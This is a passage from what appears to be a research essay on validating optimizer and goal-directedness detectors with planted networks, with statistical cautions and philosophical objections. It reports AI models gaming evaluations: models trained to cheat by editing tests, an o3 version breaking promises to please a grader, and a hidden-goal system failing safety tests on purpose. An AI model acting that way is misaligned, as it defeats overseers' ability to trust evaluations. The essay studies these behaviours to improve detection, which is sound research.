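| Discovery, both inputs as mechanisms | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 2 | 12 |
| MEG, normal table, cheese only | 1 of 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 of 2 | 2 |
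| MEG, normal table, two targets | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 2 | 2 |
| MEG, normal table, every variable | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 2 | 2 |
| MEG, mixed, cheese only | 1 of 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 of 2 | 4 |
| MEG, mixed, two targets | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 2 | 4 |
| MEG, mixed, every variable | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 2 | 4 |

Each method has one perfect row and at least one useless one. Agent discovery with no mechanisms flags nothing. MEG flags all four networks in three of its six rows, and those rows look perfect if only hits are counted. A tester who tried all nine set-ups and published the best could report a flawless detector with either method, which is the main reason to fix the set-up before testing.

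A perfect row of results, even one obtained honestly, is weak evidence when there are only four networks. A detector that tossed a coin to decide whether each network contained an optimizer would be right about all four one time in sixteen.

Both methods do worse once the test set also includes the altered Q, the echo network that matches its answers, and the lookup table that copies P. The best discovery set-up now finds two of the three planners and flags one of the four controls, while the best MEG set-up finds all three planners and flags two controls.

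### Two cautions about small numbers

A detector that raises no alarm on 30 controls may still have a false-positive rate close to 10%. If the true rate is p, the chance of no alarms in 30 independent controls is (1 − p)^30, which falls to 5% only when p reaches 0.095. The test therefore rules out only rates above about 10% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 controls with no alarms, and the corridor's two controls would leave it at 78%. The same arithmetic applies to misses, so 30 hits out of 30 still allow a miss rate of nearly 10%. These limits assume independent controls, and 30 retrainings of reflex R would be closer to one control than to 30.

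The share of a detector's alarms that are correct depends on how common optimizers are in the networks it is used on. Suppose a detector has a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-positive rate, and 1% of networks contain an optimizer. Among 10,000 networks, it would flag 90 of the 100 that contain an optimizer and 495 of the 9,900 that don't, so only about 15% of its alarms would be correct. On a test set where half the networks have planted optimizers, about 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

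For half the alarms to be right at that 1% frequency, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.9%, and demonstrating such a rate takes roughly 330 controls without an alarm. Running a second detector of the same quality on the flagged networks would raise the share of correct alarms from 15% to 77% if the two detectors made mistakes independently. Agent discovery and MEG don't, because both wrongly flag the lookup table that copies P. Nobody knows how common optimizers are among trained networks, so the 1% is only an illustration. But a test set with equal numbers of plants and controls will overstate the share of correct alarms whenever optimizers make up less than half of trained networks.

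### A measure tested on models with known loyalties

The closest thing to a full validation on large models concerns reward-seeking, the tendency to do whatever one believes the grader rewards. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measure this tendency by changing what a model believes. They train one copy of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides. These might state, for instance, that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python) and that users prefer loops. A second copy learns the reverse. If f is the coding feature, G the grader and D the rival authority, the measure is

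gap = logit R(G prefers f, D does not) − logit R(D prefers f, G does not)

where R is how often the copy's code shows the feature and logit p is log(p / (1 − p)). The logit keeps the measure sensitive when a rate is already near 0 or 1. A positive gap means that behaviour follows the grader. The principle resembles reversing the landing table in the corridor.

To test the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, each to serve a known authority: the grader, the users, or OpenAI's leadership. They ordered the original model to please one authority in tasks where the three wanted different things, and kept the runs in which it did so. They then rewrote the reasoning in those runs so that the loyalty appeared to be the model's own, and trained on the rewritten runs. Before applying the measure, they checked whether the training had worked.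 When asked directly what they optimised for, the grader, user and leadership models named the intended authority 99%, 82% and 94% of the time. On 54 held-out tasks each, the models chose the intended authority's preferred option 67%, 72% and 70% of the time.

The next test was whether the measure could recover these loyalties on four sets of coding tasks. It used three coding features and added EU law as a rival that should matter little to the models. On short Python tasks, the measure recovered the loyalties of all three models, with a gap of 81 percentage points between the two copies of the grader model when users were the rival. Averaged over the features, 33 of the 36 gaps had the right sign. When scored by rank, the true authority came above all its rivals in nine of the twelve combinations of model and task set. All three failures were for the user model, which slightly favoured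 the grader on every task set except the short Python tasks.

Højmark and colleagues blame the user model rather than the measure. They say that the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and that the user model had learned its loyalty least well. That is plausible, and the gap did move towards users relative to the original model on all four task sets. Their own checks give mixed evidence, though. The user model gave the weakest answers when asked directly but had the highest rate of loyal choices on the held-out tasks. Fixing a pass mark for the plants before the measurements would have settled whether the measure missed planted loyalties or the planting had failed.

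An earlier version of the method taught each model about only one authority at a time. It failed completely, because the shift was about the same whichever authority the documents described. The cause was visible in the models' written reasoning. For example, a model loyal to OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required list comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must want to comply, and wrote list comprehensions. Putting two authorities in direct conflict removed this confusion. Anyone who had tested the earlier version only on the original model, without plants, could easily have mistaken the shift for a finding.

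The study also includes two planted models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which had trained them on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues used the same documents and settings on these models. On short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader, measured as a difference in how often list comprehensions appeared, rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood had separately formed the impression that the first model had internalised its training more than the second. The pattern did not hold on one task set for Kimi, where the model hardly ever used one of the three features, regardless of the documents.

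The belief training used to measure loyalty can also weaken it. After this training, the three loyal models chose their own authority's option only 37% to 46% of the time, though still about three times as often as either of the other options. Most results rest on a single fine-tuning run per condition. Højmark and colleagues repeated one condition five times on a smaller model and found final rates between 82% and 86%, but the five runs shared more than 80% of their documents and used an older recipe, so the true spread is probably wider. They also had to revise the recipe and the documents many times to get reliable results, and they acknowledge that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

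The bigger weakness in the design is the lack of a model known to have no loyalty. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b showed a gap of 33 points towards the grader, and it is unclear whether this was a false positive or a correct reading. The study is good evidence that the measure can distinguish one target from another, but weak evidence about how often it would detect a target where there is none. The planted loyalties also show in behaviour, but the researchers did not establish that a planner produces them.

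After testing the measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. Each version required 36 fine-tuned copies to cover three features, six pairs of authorities and both directions. In a separate test of honesty, a late version broke an explicit promise 87% of the time when its documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they stated that it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The correct values for o3 are unknown, so confidence in these numbers depends on the tests with planted optimizers.

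### Published trials so far

No published study appears to have run either the agent-discovery algorithms or MEG on networks with planted optimizers, though an informal trial on a blog or forum could have escaped notice. As far as the research literature goes, the hit and false-positive rates of both methods on such networks are unknown. The corridor tally cannot supply these rates because it is only arithmetic on four tiny networks.

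Researchers working on other measures also lack reliable ground truth to test against. Xu and Rivera write that ground truth is hard to establish when definitions of goal-directedness differ, and according to the grid-world study, no established method reliably attributes goals to agents.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* reports the most discouraging result. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Each task was to separate two clouds of points, with different clouds in each task. They then trained linear and non-linear probes to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned, and both kinds did no better than chance. They conclude that a network does not encode its goal directly, because too many different settings of the weights achieve the same thing.

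That conclusion seems too strong. Reordering a network's hidden units changes the list of weights without changing what the network computes, and a simple probe can't account for that. The language models that Goworek and colleagues tested did identify every game-playing network from its weights. Sorting points into two groups also doesn't involve comparing actions by their outcomes, so all 1,000 networks would count as controls under the corridor's answer key.

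## What false positives and misses reveal

Counts of hits and errors show how often a detector goes wrong but not why. A detector may miss a planted optimizer because its method is weak, because the experimenter set up the test badly, or because the optimizer isn't working. Only a weak method counts against the detector, so the experimenter has to find the cause before drawing a conclusion from the score.

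### Changing one thing at a time

The builder first repeats the two checks from the planting stage on the network, changing the target and disabling the planner. If the output no longer depends on the planner, the answer key is wrong. The experimenter then reruns the detector with new random seeds, because a verdict that changes with the seed depends partly on chance. If the verdict is stable, the experimenter changes one feature of the test at a time and checks whether the verdict changes.

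| Change | What a different verdict shows |
|---|---|
| Try a wider range of interventions | The first test covered too few conditions. |
| Add or remove target variables | The first list left out the real target, or was so rich that any behaviour could pass for a goal. |
| Relabel an input as a mechanism or an observation | The verdict depends on the experimenter's modelling choices as well as on the network. |
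| Reduce the network's noise | The detector treats unreliable pursuit of a goal as no pursuit. |
| Make the task easier | The detector treats a lack of ability as the lack of a goal. |

An error that persists through every change comes from the detector. For example, MEG fails to separate the echo network, which does not plan, from planner Q under any mixture of landing tables.

When a test has two faults, fixing only one may not change the score. Suppose a network always plays left until it receives a secret code, then behaves like Q, which plans to land left. The experimenter uses the normal and reversed tables equally often, never supplies the code, and measures only whether the network gets the cheese. MEG is 0. Supplying the code alone leaves it at 0, because Q gets the cheese half the time. Adding the landing cell as a target without supplying the code also leaves it at 0, because a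 network that always plays left lands left half the time. Making both changes raises MEG to 0.69. Before concluding that the detector is at fault, the experimenter should therefore try pairs of changes, of which there are ten if five changes are possible.

Correct verdicts need checking too. With the normal table and the cheese as the only target, MEG correctly gives constant K a score of 0, but only because the left cell was not included as a target. Adding it raises K's score to 0.69, and this false positive disappears only when the reversed table is used.

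### Reflexes that pass for planners

Reflex R, which always plays the cheese's side, sets off an alarm under the normal table because there it does exactly what a planner would do. If the alarm stops when the reversed table appears, the experimenter had tried too few conditions. The number of reversed trials needed follows from the definition of MEG. If the reversed table comes up in a share s of the trials, R scores

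log 2 + s·log s + (1 − s)·log(1 − s)

for the cheese, which falls below half the maximum once s passes about 0.11. One reversed trial in ten is not quite enough.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such changes could separate true goals, which still predict behaviour when conditions shift, from spurious ones that coincide with them in one setting. Kenton and colleagues similarly object that the method of Orseau and colleagues, which compares goals with reflex rules, considers only what a system actually does, so it could mistake an accidentally suitable rock for an agent. In the corridor, though, the method gives R a probability of being an agent of 0.74 under the normal table and 0.0003 when both tables are in use. Much of the fault they describe comes from the choice of conditions, and any behavioural detector can have the same fault.

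Testing under a wider range of conditions can also cause misses. A planner may fail in unfamiliar conditions because its predictions are out of date, and the test that rules out R as an optimizer would then rule out the planner too.

### When behaviour and mechanism disagree

Suppose a builder changes planner P, which goes for the cheese, so that it always predicts with the normal table. This fixed-map planner still works out where each action would land and picks the one it predicts will reach the cheese, but its predictions are wrong whenever the real table differs. It picks the cheese's side on all eight inputs, as R does. The lookup table that stores P's answers instead acts as P does on every input, without working out where any action would land.

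| Network | Action depends on the landing table | Compares actions by predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| P | yes | yes |
| Lookup table copied from P | yes | no |
| Fixed-map planner | no | yes |
| R | no | no |

No intervention on the corridor can distinguish P from its copy, or the fixed-map planner from R. Whether a detector is wrong to report an optimizer in the copy depends on the definition of an optimizer. The report is correct by Dennett's standard, because the intentional stance works as well for predicting the copy as for predicting P, but it is a false positive by the internal standard of Hubinger and colleagues, because the copy runs no search.

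A practical argument for the behavioural definition is that the copy gets the cheese as reliably as P does under every table, so anyone who wanted to keep the cheese would have equal reason to worry about both. On this view, the lookup table inherited a goal from the planner that filled it in, much as Kenton and colleagues' thermostat owes its agency to its designers.

The argument for the internal definition is about untested situations. Hubinger and colleagues expect an optimizer to keep pursuing its objective when conditions change, because it computes its outputs from that objective. A table only stores answers, so if a corridor is too large for the builder to copy every answer, the table's behaviour on the missing inputs depends on whatever the builder put there. In a corridor with two cells the table is complete, so the argument doesn't apply.

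Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish the behavioural objective, which is the goal that a perfect method of inferring goals from behaviour would recover, from the mesa-objective, which is the goal the network actively uses in its search. A detector that sees only behaviour can recover at most the behavioural objective. In the lookup table it correctly recovers "get the cheese", but the table has no mesa-objective.

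It isn't obvious which definition matters for safety. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues explain that their underlying worry is a system that pushes towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and they assume search gives a system enough structure to have coherent objectives. They say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. The internal definition is therefore partly a proxy for a worry about behaviour. It seems best to score every detector twice, once against each column of the table. A detector that flags the copy but not the fixed-map planner scores perfectly on adaptation and makes two errors on internal search.

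### Planners that look aimless

The noisy version of P picks the better action 70% of the time and scores 0.08 nats on MEG, far below a threshold of half the maximum. The score measures how strongly the goal shapes each choice, so running more trials will not raise it, but more trials do show whether it is really above 0. The observed choices are typically about 5 times as probable under the goal as under uniform guessing after 20 trials, and about 3,700 times as probable after 100. A detector that reports any score reliably above 0 would therefore find the planner, but it would also flag R whenever the two tables are out of balance. With the reversed table in 40% of trials, R scores 0.02, and a long enough run will show that this is above 0 too.

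Whoever built the planner can check this by removing the noise. The score then jumps to 0.69, which shows that the planner was intact and had scored low because it acted unreliably rather than because it lacked a goal. In an extreme case from MacDermott and colleagues' results in the CliffWorld grid, a policy that acted at random with probability 0.8 scored 0.001 nats for the environment's reward, although it still made its planned move at least a fifth of the time. When the random share went up to 0.9, the score rose slightly, to 0.008, so at that level of noise it no longer tracks how much planning is left.

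An experimenter usually cannot remove an ordinary network's errors but can make its task easier. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, a language-model agent with the same goal in its prompt chose an optimal move every time in open grids and 66.6% of the time in full mazes. Someone who tested it only in mazes might conclude that it cared little about the goal, but the results in open grids show that limited ability caused much of the error.

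However, the easy condition again fails to separate planners from reflexes. In an open grid, every step closer to the goal is optimal, so a reflex that always steps closer would also score 100%. Making a task easier can therefore help a weak planner pass while also letting a strong reflex pass. It is better to make the prediction easier while keeping the effects of actions unfamiliar, as in the corridor, where the reversed table is unfamiliar to a reflex but easy to work out.

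Mistakes may also be systematic. The same agent tended to choose a route with a useless key on it over an equally short one without, which clumsiness alone would not explain. It succeeded in 71.4% of runs with the key in the grid and 75.5% without it, although with about 100 runs of each kind, that gap could easily be chance. An experimenter who sees many errors should check whether they favour some object before attributing them to noise. The study also mentions that a system with a hidden goal might fail a safety test on purpose. Making the task easier would not expose that, since the system could fail the easy version too.

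### Targets that nobody measured

Planner Q scores low on goal-directedness if the experimenter measures only whether it gets the cheese, but not if the landing cell is also a target. When adding a variable changes the verdict like this, the low score came from an incomplete list of targets, not from the network.

It is possible to say more than this about a low score, because no prediction can beat a network's own action probabilities on average log score. MEG for any goal is therefore at most

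log |D| − (entropy of the network's policy)

where |D| is the number of available actions. A network that tosses a fair coin has a limit of 0, and no choice of target could raise its score. Under the normal and reversed tables, Q never tosses a coin, so its limit is 0.69. A score of 0 for the cheese then leaves all of its regularity unexplained.

The gap between the limit and the score is a sign that the behaviour has some structure that no listed goal accounts for. It doesn't prove there is a hidden target, because R leaves the same gap when the tables are mixed. The experimenter can add outcome variables one at a time to see whether any closes the gap, leaving out variables that reveal the network's own actions. If none does, a reflex rule may fit better, and Orseau and colleagues' comparison can test that.

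In agent discovery, a missing variable tends to produce a wrong label rather than a low score, as when the thermometer was labeled the decision in a model that left out its blueprint. An experimenter who finds a wrong decision label should therefore look for a missing variable further upstream before concluding that the algorithm has failed.

### Whether there is a fact to get right

This diagnosis assumes that a verdict can be right or wrong, but several philosophers and AI researchers argue that whether a system is an agent depends on the observer and how they describe it.

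Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, start from a definition with four parts. An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that an observer has to make a choice in order to apply each part:

- **Boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr used the example of a person holding a stick, which counts as part of the person or as part of the surroundings depending on the activity. An engineer can likewise draw the boundary of a learning program around the whole neural network or only its last few layers.
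- **Source of action.** Kenton and colleagues' algorithm gives different answers for different choices of variables, as they say themselves.
- **Goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can pass for a device with the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. To call this goal meaningless, an observer needs some further principle.
- **Adaptation.** A fixed rule from inputs to actions adapts if any change of output counts. It does not adapt if one looks at the rule, which never changes.

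Abel and colleagues call the set of such choices a reference frame and conclude that any measurement of agency depends on it. They leave open how to choose a frame and do not formally prove their claim.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that every system has at least one permissible description as if it had beliefs and a goal, though the description may be trivial. They imagine a theorist who knows exactly how a system, such as a robot, would respond to any sequence of inputs. The theorist may attribute to the system any beliefs about its surroundings, true or not, and any event as its goal. The description is permissible if the system's behaviour gives the best possible chance of achieving that goal in the imagined surroundings. McGregor and colleagues also prove that a system is the only optimal one for some description exactly when its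 behaviour has no randomness.

The second result rests on imagining an environment in which the system must do exactly what it does, and any deviation permanently ruins its chances. McGregor and colleagues call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for the hope of recognising agents by special features of their behaviour.

The corridor example shows that these interpretations can be plausible. R counts as a perfect agent if we assume that it wants the cheese and believes that every action leads to the cell of the same name. The fixed-map planner fits this description in its internal workings as well as its behavior.

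A system that acts randomly may also be pursuing a goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) extends the framework to systems with limited abilities, using a puzzle about an absent-minded driver. In a simple version, the driver must take the second of two exits that look the same but cannot remember whether one has already gone by. If the driver leaves at each exit with probability p, the chance of success is (1 − p)·p, which is highest at p = ½. The best policy for a driver without memory is therefore to toss a fair coin at each exit. MEG gives that policy a score of 0 because it is identical to choosing uniformly at random.

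In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard challenge MEG and related measures by changing the mouse example until the measure fails. They replace the cheese with a black hole that the mouse falls into whichever way it goes. All behaviour is then equally good, and whether the mouse counts as a collector of black holes depends on how the modeller sets up the problem. They also imagine two mice that each have to guess what the other will do. A model of one agent in an environment that does not react to it leaves this out, and models that include it soon become too large to compute. Finally, a goal may lie partly outside the agent. If a mouse looks for something yellow, an observer who knows that the yellow thing is cheese may describe the goal in a way that matches nothing inside the mouse. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes the fit between a system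 and the framework chosen to model it.

#### The reply from planting

The builder of Q knows from its weights that it selects for landing left, and can confirm this by changing the target and checking that the behaviour changes to match. How Q was built and how it responds to such changes don't depend on the stance an observer takes, so a detector that identifies the cheese as Q's target is factually wrong.

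The strongest reply to Abel and colleagues can accept their claim that agency is relative to a frame of reference. A car's speed is also relative to a frame, but a speedometer can still be wrong once the frame is fixed. In a planted test, the builder fixes the frame by setting the boundary at the network's inputs and outputs and stating which variables count, so a detector's verdict is correct or incorrect relative to that frame. However, if two detectors assume different frames, the tester must report two scores instead of ranking the detectors on one scale.

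The reply only half succeeds against McGregor and colleagues. Their theorem concerns what behaviour can reveal, whereas the builder also knows the weights. There is therefore a fact about whether a network compares actions by outcome, but the theorem gives a reason to doubt that a behavioural detector can find it. The fixed-map planner supports that doubt. However, the theorem allows the theorist to choose the imagined surroundings as freely as the goal. MEG uses the real environment and excludes the network's own actions from the targets, so it cannot describe R as a cheese-seeker with a mistaken belief about the corridor. Such restrictions avoid the theorem, but they also rule out agents with false beliefs, which real agents often have. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not yet provide a way to distinguish a natural description from a contrived one.

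Rajcic and Søgaard's point about outside goals affects even a hand-written planner. P has an input for the cheese's side and lands on the cell that input indicates. If someone replaced the cheese with a mousetrap and left the input unchanged, P would land on the mousetrap. Its weights define the target as "the cell indicated by this input", and the word "cheese" comes from the builder's description of the corridor. The answer key should therefore state the target in terms of inputs and outcomes that the experimenter can change separately.

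The reply is also limited because someone had to choose the answer key's definition of a planner, and a stricter definition would change the key even if the weights stayed the same. A second limit is that the facts about construction are clear only when the builder wrote the weights, which nobody does for a language model trained to have a hidden objective.

Planting can therefore test whether a detector finds a specified mechanism or pattern of response, but not whether either one counts as agency. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and use them only in settings where those assumptions hold, which is all a planted test requires.

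### What carries over to ordinary trained networks

If a detector misses planner P when there is no noise, every landing table is in use and the right target is on its list, there is little reason to trust it on a trained network. There, the planner may be noisy, the important conditions are unknown and the target has to be guessed. A detector that finds P has passed a test without these difficulties, so it may still fail on a trained network.

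Failing a test on easy plants can be stronger evidence than passing it. As an invented example, suppose a detector that works on trained networks would pass 95% of the time, while one that doesn't would still pass 60% of the time by picking up some convenient feature of the plants. If the detector starts with a 50% chance of working on trained networks, a pass raises that to about 61% and a failure lowers it to about 11%.

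How much a failure counts against a method depends on its cause. If testing under a wider range of conditions removes the error, the failure counts against the test set-up. A false positive on the lookup table counts against a detector only if its user cares about internal search. A detector that reads weights may fail on hand-written networks because their weights look nothing like those it is normally used on, so it is worth testing on trained plants before discarding it. A failure is damaging when the plant resembles the networks the method is meant for and is easier to analyze.

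A success is stronger evidence that a detector works when a poor detector would probably have failed. Finding a planner that acts only on a trigger, or telling Q from the echo network, is therefore stronger evidence than finding P repeatedly. Even so, trained networks may pursue goals in ways that no one has planted. Rajcic and Søgaard point to research on mice in which brain cells encoded progress through the steps of a task, without needing an explicit representation of the goal. A network that worked this way could reach its target reliably, but a detector that had found every planted planner with an explicit target might still miss it.

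The early version of Højmark and colleagues' measure of reward-seeking failed on models with known loyalties, which was enough to rule it out. The later version succeeded, which made it reasonable to apply to OpenAI's o3. That success did not establish that the o3 readings were correct, because o3 acquired whatever loyalties it has through a different kind of training.
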